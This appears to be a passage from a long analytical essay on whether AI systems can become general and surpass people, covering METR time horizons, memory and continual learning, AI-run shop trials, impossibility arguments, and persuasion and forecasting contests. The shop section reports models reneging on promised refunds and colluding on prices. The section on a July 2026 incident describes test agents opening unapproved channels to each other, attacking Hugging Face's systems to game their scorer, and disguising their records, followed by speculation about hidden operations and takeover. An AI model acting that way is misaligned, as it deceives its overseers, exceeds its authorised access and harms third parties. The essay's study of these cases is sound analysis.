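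METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those. The times for the other 26 were estimates. The figure for Mythos Preview therefore shows that the model had exceeded the range the test could measure reliably, but gives little indication of how far.

In November 2026 METR released a new version of its test with much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons, the length of tasks that models can finish, were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 40 hours would reach a working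 year of 2,000 hours after five to six doublings, or about 20 months.

Two other analyses of METR's data found weaknesses in its method. METR treats its figure for how long each task takes a human as exact, although the figure may come from one or two attempts or from a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon measured at 40 hours could really be 17 or 92 hours.

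A second problem is that multiplying the human time by the same factor doesn't always make tasks harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026) used the same 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early progress, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, less impressive than it looks, but it doesn't affect the later progress, where the tasks are longer.

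### The same models at work

Most jobs are messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. According to OpenAI figures reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 46% of the two- to four-hour assignments in its own researchers' work without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

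These results are far below what the benchmark suggests. With a horizon of 40 hours and *k* at 1, the formula gives an 87% chance of success on a six-hour task, while OpenAI's agents succeeded 35% of the time. The value of *k* is only a guess, and OpenAI counts success differently, but neither is likely to explain such a large gap. METR's explanation probably accounts for most of it. Its human times come from people who are new to the project, whereas an experienced researcher already knows the code and its history. A task that takes the researcher six hours might take a newcomer several days.

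Ramez Naam, the computer scientist whom Pinker quotes on chip factories, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and work inside OpenAI and Google is growing. He points out that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than influential forecasts implied. He thinks forecasters should rely on data from real work, and he is right that a forecast of what AI will do at work should start there. But the agents' success rate on the longer assignments more than doubled in seven months, so the data from real work gives no sign that progress has stopped.

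Agents have particular trouble with judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI system that nobody directs would need judgment to decide what is worth doing next, because no automatic check can determine that.

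Even a perfect score on long tasks would not show that a system can keep going by itself. METR warns that a time horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish much faster than people, so a model with a 16-hour horizon might stop work after two hours. METR also does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because nothing learned from one is needed for the next. Similarly, a system that did a thousand separate jobs in a year, starting fresh each time, would be busy all year without having an ongoing existence.

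### Notes and lasting changes

A large language model keeps information in its weights and its context. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The context is the text the model processes during a session, which Brooks calls the token buffer. Developers usually fix the weights before releasing the model. When a session ends, the context is gone, and the next session starts from the same weights.

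The simplest remedy is to keep notes outside the model. Software saves a summary of the conversation to a file and puts the relevant parts into the context next time. OpenAI began adding such a memory to ChatGPT in 2024, and a year later extended it to draw on all of a user's past conversations. With these notes, a chatbot can remember from one session to the next that a user is allergic to nuts. In January 2024, Brooks complained that ChatGPT had no updatable memory beyond its buffer, which was true for most users then but soon went out of date.

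Learning requires more than keeping notes. The American patient Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, which is awkward at first. He improved over three days, though he never remembered having done it before. A chatbot with notes is roughly his opposite, because it can look up that it did a task yesterday but has not become any better at the task through practice.

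Notes can hold methods as well as facts, so the contrast isn't complete. An agent that saves a program it wrote to solve a problem can solve the same problem in seconds the next day. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra carried forward its own notation from move to move. Notes may be enough for skills that someone can write down, but they work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as knowing when a customer is about to lose patience. The right note can also be hard to find in a long file.

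Changing the weights is difficult because learning something new can erase what a network learned before. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network to add one to other numbers, and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it lost the first, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights store many facts, so adjusting them for a new fact can damage old ones.

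The problem of adding knowledge without this damage is called continual learning. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues reported teaching a language model new facts. After ordinary retraining, its score on an unrelated set of general questions fell by 89%. They then used a model with a large store of separate memory slots and updated only the slots most relevant to the new facts. This model learned as much, and its score fell by only 11%.

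Earlier that year, a group at MIT had tried a different approach, letting a model write its own study notes about a passage and then retrain on them. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without being shown it again, compared with 33.5% after retraining on the passage itself. But as it studied more passages one after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

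Some companies already retrain their models using data on how people use them. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes programming software, said it was doing this several times a day with the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, based on which suggestions people accepted. People designed and ran that process, and it improved one narrow skill.

In January 2026 Brooks said he thought a language model would need some form of episodic memory, meaning a record of particular events, and probably continuous updating of the model to handle long-term context. He accepted that people were working on both, but thought the work had "a ways to go". The experiments fit that assessment, and they also suggest that the two needs can be met separately. An agent with good notes and fixed weights might meet the first and be useful for months.

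Success in building models that keep learning after release would make safety testing harder. A regulator can rely on tests done before release partly because a model's weights stay the same afterward. If a model kept changing its weights as it worked, the results would describe only an earlier version of it.

### Running a shop

Trials in which an AI runs a small business test memory, learning and long tasks together. In February 2025 the company Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. It tests whether the model can keep doing these tasks, which are easy on any one day, for months of simulated time. Only the most recent part of the record fits in the model's context, but it has notes to help it.

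Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of about $2,200, while one person who tried the game finished with $844. But in its worst run, it ended with less than it started with. It wrongly concluded that the business had failed, tried to close it, and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. The other models also had runs that collapsed after a small mistake, such as assuming that a delivery had arrived. The collapses didn't coincide with the context filling up, so a shortage of memory doesn't explain them. The models were bad at recovering from errors, which matters much more in long tasks than in short ones.

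Anthropic and Andon Labs then had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude turned down $100 for drinks that cost about $15, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When a customer pointed out that a discount for Anthropic employees made little sense because nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, Claude announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. At one point it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

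The discounts are the clearest evidence about learning. The shopkeeper received good advice, agreed with it and wrote down a plan, but then returned to its earlier behavior. Human managers can do this too, though usually less readily.

By December 2025, after further trials with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, the shop had largely stopped losing money and had opened branches in New York and London. That month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that its journalists had talked the AI running a machine in their newsroom into giving away nearly everything, including a PlayStation 5, which left the business more than $1,000 in debt. The two results are compatible, because Anthropic's staff were mostly buying snacks and the journalists were trying hard to ruin the business. To run a shop independently, an AI would have to cope with customers like the journalists.

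Progress was faster in the simulation, where nobody played such tricks. Andon Labs made a harder version that lasts a simulated year, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average. It also promised refunds that it never sent and agreed on prices with competing machines. People had instructed it to do whatever it took to maximize its balance, but they had not asked it to commit fraud.

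Whether these shopkeepers had an ongoing existence depends on what "system" means. If it means the model alone, they did not, since the weights were the same at the end of the month as at the beginning. If it also includes the model's notes, bank balance and stock, no day repeated another, and an order placed on Monday had consequences on Thursday. This larger system passes the one test Brooks wrote down, but only because people kept restocking the refrigerator and paying for the computers. That dependence excludes it from what the 2016 panel called "self-sustaining" and from the category of self-sustaining AI that Hendrycks and colleagues keep separate from AGI.

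### Aims that nobody assigned

An AI shopkeeper told to make money has an aim that somebody gave it. The strongest evidence of agents pursuing other aims comes from the security incident at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' skill at finding weaknesses in software, and some of them attacked Hugging Face's systems over several days.

About 1,200 AI agents, each meant to work alone, found a way to communicate that nobody had approved. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate on its premises for a total of six days, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, published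 a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

The agents could already work out the answers to their tests, though Cotra had assumed that they were trying to steal them. But they expected the automatic scorer to check whether they had obtained the answers in the intended way. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer to find better ways to fool it. Some also tried disguising the records of what they had done.

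On one reading, this was a large group pursuing a goal that nobody had authorized. Cotra's best evidence for this is how the agents treated one another. Some put their own tests at risk so that the others could learn something, and several volunteers ended their runs early. Agents often tried to improve what they called the swarm even when this didn't help with their own tasks. Some projects also outlasted any single agent, because new agents could read the messages and continue the work.

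A reader who commented on Cotra's account preferred the simpler explanation that each system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do so. This fits most of what happened, since there would have been no scorer to fool without the test. It also matches Russell's example of the coffee robot, in which an ordinary task gives a capable machine reasons to do things that nobody mentioned.

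The simpler explanation does not easily account for the sacrifices, because an agent that cares only about passing its own test has no reason to fail it for the sake of the others. The agents may have taken the joint project to be their real task, or they may have been imitating how teammates write to one another, which is common in the text that language models learn from. Either would help explain the sacrifices. But in both cases the agents were no longer doing what OpenAI had assigned, and each had acquired its new aim from other agents.

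The panel's 2016 statement therefore needs qualifying. The agents had an aim that nobody set for them, though it grew out of one they had been given. It wasn't long-term, because it would have become pointless when the testing stopped, and it wasn't self-sustaining, because OpenAI supplied the computers. An aim that lasted into an agent's next, unrelated assignment would be much stronger evidence against the panel's statement. The investigators did not report one, but they could easily have missed it, because they studied only the activity between July 7 and July 13, and agents that disguise their records are hard to study.

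Cotra draws a more alarming conclusion, writing that the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover compared with the cheating documented six months earlier. No scale exists for measuring this, and she presents it as her personal view. More specifically, she predicts that within six months agents will probably be capable of starting and sustaining a hidden operation inside an AI company. She thinks a takeover could plausibly follow as the company hands more of its work to AI systems and the operation draws in newer models. One reader objected that most routes to a takeover would not be available so soon. Another replied that she was predicting only the first step within six months, which fits her argument.

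The agents would have to want to take that first step, as well as be able to. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, and Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been concerned about people rather than the scorer. A pattern of cheating on tests doesn't show that agents would want to take that step, but after July it is no longer reasonable to assume that they would stick to the tasks they are given.

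A group of short-lived agents could keep a dangerous hidden operation of this kind going for months. Each agent could stop after a few hours and learn nothing that changed its weights, as long as it left messages for those that came next. Companies and armies outlive their members in much the same way. Brooks may well be right that nobody will build his artificial mouse before 2030, but such an operation would not require one.

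## Whether such a machine can exist and how far it could surpass people

Brooks expects building an artificial mouse to take a long time, but he doesn't say it is impossible. Other critics argue that no computer could ever have general intelligence. If they are right, nobody needs to fear AGI itself, although a large group of more limited AI agents could still do serious harm.

### The argument from the brain

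The best reason to think AGI possible is that general intelligence already exists, in a physical object that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) built an argument on this in *The Singularity*. *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI* quotes its steps, which in slightly simpler words are:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
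3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a machine with human-level intelligence, and "before long" to mean within centuries. Emulating a brain means copying the workings of its parts in software, closely enough that the copy behaves as the brain would.

Many philosophers doubt that such a copy would be conscious. Their doubt matters much less to people who fear what a copy might do than to those who hope to live on as one. Although a simulated storm makes nobody wet, a simulated accountant can produce a real tax return. Similarly, a copy would be a danger to a bank if it could plan a robbery, whether or not it felt anything.

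The second step is harder to defend. An essay in The New Atlantis objects that nobody can emulate a brain without knowing which of its physical properties to leave out. Engineers can ignore most of what happens inside a computer chip because they designed it so that only the ones and zeros matter, but nobody designed neurons that way. An emulation that left out too much might not think at all, and one that included every molecule would need an absurdly large computer. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Biologists published a map of the worm's neural connections in 1986, but more than thirty years later researchers still had no simulation that reproduced everything the worm does.

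The worm is a good reason to doubt the date, but it doesn't show that emulation is impossible. Chalmers's second argument, which doesn't depend on copying, is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. This is plausible but far from certain, since evolution took billions of years and operated across an entire planet.

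Neither argument shows that machines could go far beyond people. Chalmers himself points out that copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Engineers could run the copy faster, which would be a large advantage, but to make it think better they would need a method that they could keep improving.

### Two attempts to prove it impossible

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject Chalmers's second step. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that intelligence belongs to a complex system, a brain and body that constantly interact with their surroundings. Such a system keeps changing, and its parts behave differently in different contexts, so its past behavior isn't representative of what it will do next. They conclude that no mathematical model can capture the system well enough to behave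 as it does. Since a computer can only run mathematical models, they argue, no computer can have human intelligence.

If this argument were sound, it would prove much more than Brooks claims, because it would rule out AGI on any digital computer at any date, whether engineers copied a brain, trained a network or wrote every rule by hand. It would be harder to apply to Carlsmith's APS systems, because they need only a few skills that bring power, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can be very good at narrow tasks.

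The argument is weakest in assuming that a model has to capture a particular system exactly. The weather is also a complex system, and nobody can predict which storms will form next month, but a weather simulation still produces storms that grow, move and fade as real ones do. To make an artificial mind, engineers would need a program that says sensible things, not one that predicts what a particular person will say. The program might work quite differently from a brain, as an airplane works differently from a bird.

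The book, which came out about three months before ChatGPT, has a chapter arguing that machines will not master human language. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat by text with a person and a machine for five minutes, then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a human persona, the judges picked it as the person 73% of the time. Five minutes of chat is not mastery of a language, as a defender of the book could reply. But the argument includes no estimate of how well a machine could converse before reaching its limit, so it is hard to know what result would count against it.

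A second proof of impossibility concerns only machines that learn from data. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues imagined an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and what a person might do in them. She wants a method that turns these examples into a reasonably short program, which only has to pick human behavior slightly more often than chance would. The researchers argued that even this is intractable, meaning that as the situations become more complex, the computing time soon exceeds anything available.

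This would be a very important result if it were sound, because learning from data is how companies make their leading models. It would not rule out emulating a brain, and it would not clearly rule out a machine that was extremely competent without behaving like a person.

Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in the proof, which he explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The original paper's introduction is about the pattern of situations and behavior that people actually produce, but the proof in its appendix allows any pattern that a computer could generate in a reasonable time. The proof therefore shows at most that no practical method can learn every such pattern, which leaves open whether one could learn the pattern people produce.

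To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behavior precisely, show that it is among the patterns that are hard to learn, and allow for the fact that every learning system favors some patterns over others. Children learn human behavior from far fewer examples than the imaginary engineer has. Van Rooij could answer that evolution gave them brains well suited to the task, which is surely right but leaves open whether engineers can give a machine an equally good start. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and her colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

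### Limits set by physics and logic

Physicists can say something definite about every possible computer. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, who worked at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

*k* × *T* × ln 2

of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A computer that used 20 watts, like a brain, could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

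Comparing this with the brain requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does. In a 2020 report, Carlsmith suggested that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match it, given the right software, though he allowed for a very wide range. If each operation erased a thousand bits, a computer at Landauer's limit could do about 7,000 times that many operations a second on the 20 watts a brain uses. A computer could also use more power than a brain does, since a 100-megawatt data center draws as much as five million brains.

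Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated a more fundamental limit in 2000. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy *E* to perform at most

2*E* / (π*ħ*)

operations a second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. For a kilogram of matter, with all its mass counted as energy, this comes to about 5 × 10^50. That is some 35 orders of magnitude above Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. Lloyd's ultimate laptop would be as hot as a nuclear explosion, so nobody is going to build one.

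These limits are real, but they are far too high to settle the dispute. They also apply to the number of operations, and a computer can perform a vast number of operations without being intelligent.

Logic also limits what machines can do, and *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) surveys many of these limits. Undecidability, for example, means that no program can answer every question of certain kinds, such as whether a given program will eventually stop. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, including problems with no pattern at all. But people can't always tell whether a program will stop either, and they would do no better than a machine in a world without patterns. Because these limits apply equally to people and machines, they don't show that machines must stay close to human ability.

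Most logicians reject the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that machines have a limit that human minds do not. He based it on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that such a statement is true, so her mind cannot be running those rules. Logicians object, roughly, that she can be sure of the statement only if she knows that the rules never contradict each other. She cannot be certain of that if they are the rules her own mind follows, and mathematicians do contradict themselves.

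### Hard problems, chaos and waiting

More useful limits come from problems that get harder very quickly. Suppose a planner faces a list of yes-or-no decisions and can find the best plan only by checking every combination. Ten decisions give 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, and each further decision doubles the number. A machine a million times faster than the planner can handle only about 20 more decisions in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million.

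This limits any machine that relies on speed alone, but many hard problems have structure that a clever method can use. For example, nobody knows a method that always finds the shortest route through a list of stops quickly, yet in 2006 mathematicians proved that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points after checking only a tiny fraction of the possible routes. An almost perfect answer is also often good enough, since a delivery company or an invading army can still use a route that is 1% too long.

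Chaos limits prediction in a similar way. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows into a large error about the future. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 40 days, because after about 20 doublings the error would be back to its old size. Extending the forecast by a full year would require measurements about 10^55 times more precise, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the Earth (about 10^50). The real atmosphere is probably even harder to predict, because errors about small features such as individual clouds grow much faster. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this might prevent detailed forecasts beyond a few weeks, however good the measurements were.

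No superintelligence, then, will be able to predict whether it will rain in Boston on a particular afternoon next year. But people were nowhere near this limit when they forecast the weather with hand-drawn charts. They could predict little more than a day or two ahead, while computer forecasts are now useful for about ten days. Acting in the world also requires less foresight than predicting it. A pilot, for example, can correct for gusts of wind that she couldn't predict.

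As Kelly and Pinker stressed, slow experiments limit how quickly a machine could learn. Suppose a research project takes people ten years, four spent thinking and six waiting for results. A machine that thought infinitely fast would still need six years. If it chose its experiments well and needed only half as many, it would finish in three. That would be a great advantage over human rivals, but they would still have three years to notice what the machine was doing.

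### Chollet and Yudkowsky on self-improvement

The classic reason to expect machines to far surpass people is that a clever enough machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Chalmers takes the argument from a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good.

François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He said that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body and environment, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. He added that most human ability is outside our brains, in books, tools and institutions, so a better brain alone would not achieve very much. His best evidence was the history of science. Discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, so science already improves itself. Yet he thought it progresses at a roughly steady rate, even though the number of scientists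 has grown exponentially, because each discovery makes the next one harder.

Yudkowsky replied within days that human brains evolved among hunter-gatherers but turned out to be general enough to get people to the moon. A chimpanzee raised in a house full of books doesn't become a scientist, so the brain matters as well as the surroundings. He also thought the history of science was the wrong test, because scientists' brains stayed much the same throughout, and nobody has yet seen what happens when the researchers themselves keep getting smarter.

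The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that by 2014 it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip as it had in the early 1970s. Chollet would expect this. But in the same period the number of transistors on a chip grew about a millionfold. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, the same number of chips could have supported far more than 18 times as much research. Progress would have sped up until something else limited it, such as the time needed to build factories.

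In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that researchers' neglect of new ideas could also slow AI progress. The number of papers on AI was doubling in less than two years, but more papers don't always mean more progress. They cite a study of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble catching on in fields that publish more. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades. A million copies of one AI researcher, all with the same blind spots, might neglect new ideas even more. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that self-improvement might speed up research without limit, but they expect AI to take over the work gradually.

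Chalmers, who has replied to 26 commentaries on his paper, writes in *Papers on AI and computation* that he thinks the argument for an intelligence explosion "holds up pretty well". Yudkowsky's reply shows that Chollet's evidence is not decisive, because science has never been able to improve scientists themselves very much. But it doesn't show that a machine could keep improving itself.

### A limit near the human level

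Brooks points out that everything has limits. That would be reassuring only if the limit on machine intelligence were close to human ability, and none of the limits set by physics, logic or chaos shows that it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor do try to show it for some skills. They write that speed is people's main limitation, and that it doesn't matter in most areas. It matters in chess, where machines are far ahead. But they think many other tasks have a high "irreducible error" because the outcome depends on chance, and that people already do these tasks nearly as well as possible. For example, a scandal that nobody could foresee might decide an election. They therefore predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same about persuading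 people to act against their own interests.

These claims are much better than most in this debate because evidence can count against them. But they have no deadline, so the sceptics could be proved wrong at any time and never conclusively proved right. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as persuaders' impatience or forecasters' difficulty judging how confident to be.

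### AI against expert persuaders

The best test of persuasion is a series of four experiments by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a machine.

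The 56 human debaters who faced the AI had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, each did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of them about eight more hours with a coaching tool, which let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations.

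| Persuaders | Number | Average shift compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in an earlier persuasion contest | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI models | | about 13 points |

No individual human persuader clearly beat the AI average, although the researchers made 318 estimates of how well individuals did.

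The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. It replied almost instantly, in messages of nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did only as well as the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

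This counts against the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor expected speed to be irrelevant in most areas, but in these conversations it was enough to put machines ahead of world champions. The test may have exaggerated the difference, because the debaters could not paste in prepared arguments or start typing until their partner had replied.

But the first three experiments don't test the prediction, because people can change their minds about a policy without giving anything up, and doing so may be sensible. The fourth comes closer to testing it. After a conversation with an AI or with one of 18 professional canvassers, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for this charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the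 AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of test when they discussed an earlier study, in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often donate to charity voluntarily. Giving 21 pence to Save the Children is not obviously against a person's interests. Nobody has run a proper test, in which persuaders try to talk people into something that would seriously harm them, and an ethics committee would be right to forbid one. The evidence may instead come from crime, if AI systems turn out to be much better than people at fraud.

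The effects also faded. When the researchers questioned many of the participants again in September 2026, in most cases about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to almost nothing. The effect on donations had disappeared. To keep people's support, an AI would have to keep talking to them, which would not be difficult for a chatbot they used every day.

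### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasting is easier to test fairly because the outcome shows who was right. Under a common measure called the Brier score, a forecaster who gives an event a probability *p* scores (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't, and a lower average is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The best human forecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues named superforecasters, have consistently beaten other people over many questions.

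In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still better than AI, but that on current trends AI would overtake them by the middle of 2027. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) brings together 11 of the platform's analyses. In each of four quarterly contests up to the middle of 2025, a team of professionals beat a team of the best AI forecasters, by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points. The professionals still led individual AI systems in May 2026.

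In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuous test called ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI also ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Earlier the same year, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had reported that the best AI's Brier score on such questions was about 50% worse than that of superforecasters, at 0.059 compared with 0.039.

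The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants and about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and wars. In spring 2026, people finished first and second, and an AI came third. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an AI winning the summer Cup at only 15%. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in that Cup, which ended on September 5, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

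Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim that AI systems now match superforecasters. ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute admits that these estimates become less reliable over time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment also suspects that the leading systems may be copying market prices. When an older model, GPT-4.5, was shown market prices, its forecasts followed them almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.994. Both objections are reasonable, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer.

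Dominus, a pseudonymous writer, investigated the copying in *The copier line* (2026) and found that by August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the market price. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. This weakens the evidence for AI's skill and, equally, the evidence that the superforecasters were better on those questions.

The Cup results are more recent but depend more on luck. Only two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer contest. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches.

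None of these tests measures quite what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. They said that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, and several of the tests show it only matching them. Their wording also favors teams, and the only contests between a human team and an AI team are more than a year old. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* stresses that superforecasting is a team activity and says that no leading AI company has accepted its invitation to a proper match. Many of the questions were also not about geopolitics, since half of those on ForecastBench are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia.

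Some critics proposed a clearer version. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja put a 60% chance on AI meaningfully outperforming most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. But in this version people work without AI, which makes them easier to outperform. An AI assistant improved people's accuracy by about a quarter in one experiment with 991 participants, so a good human team with modern tools is harder to beat than the superforecasters of 2024.

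The prediction therefore still stands, but it is much closer to failing than it was in 2025. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts the chance that AI systems will go far beyond the best people, rather than stop near their level, at about 70%. He is responding to Daniel Reeves, who helped run a 2010 study of sports and film revenues in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6%. If cleverer methods gain so little, people may already be near the limit. Alexander answers that sports leagues deliberately keep their games unpredictable, for example by capping what teams can spend on players, because nobody would watch otherwise. In geopolitics, skilled forecasters improve on guessing by about three times as much as they do in sports.

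He then estimates where the limit might be, using a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional forecasters about 35, and a perfect forecaster 100. Three comparisons with past progress, including one with chess, give limits of 56, 65 and 85. If a market gives a 50% chance to an event that is going to happen, a machine at one of these limits would, on average, give it 54%, 56% or 62%. He admits that the numbers are very rough. If they are roughly right, a machine could become much better than any person at forecasting and still be wrong about a great many things. Its advantage would be valuable in trading but would not let it foresee how a war will go.

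To choose a plan, a hostile machine would also need conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if it took one action instead of another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters at these questions, though they expected gradual improvement.

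### What the sceptics can still say

Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have answered these results directly. The list of their main essays in *At a glance* includes none about either contest. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said their general view of AI remained correct unless something like self-improvement broke the pattern. He looked forward to people and AI forming a "co-superintelligence".

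Their best defense is their essay's claim that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. On this view, it hardly matters whether a machine can beat a debater or a forecaster who works alone, because nobody will have to work alone. But they admit that in chess, a person with a computer can hardly do better than let the computer decide. People can also rely on an AI's help only if the AI is honest. If the danger comes from the same systems that are advising them, or from close copies, the combination of person and machine may be no safer than the machine alone.

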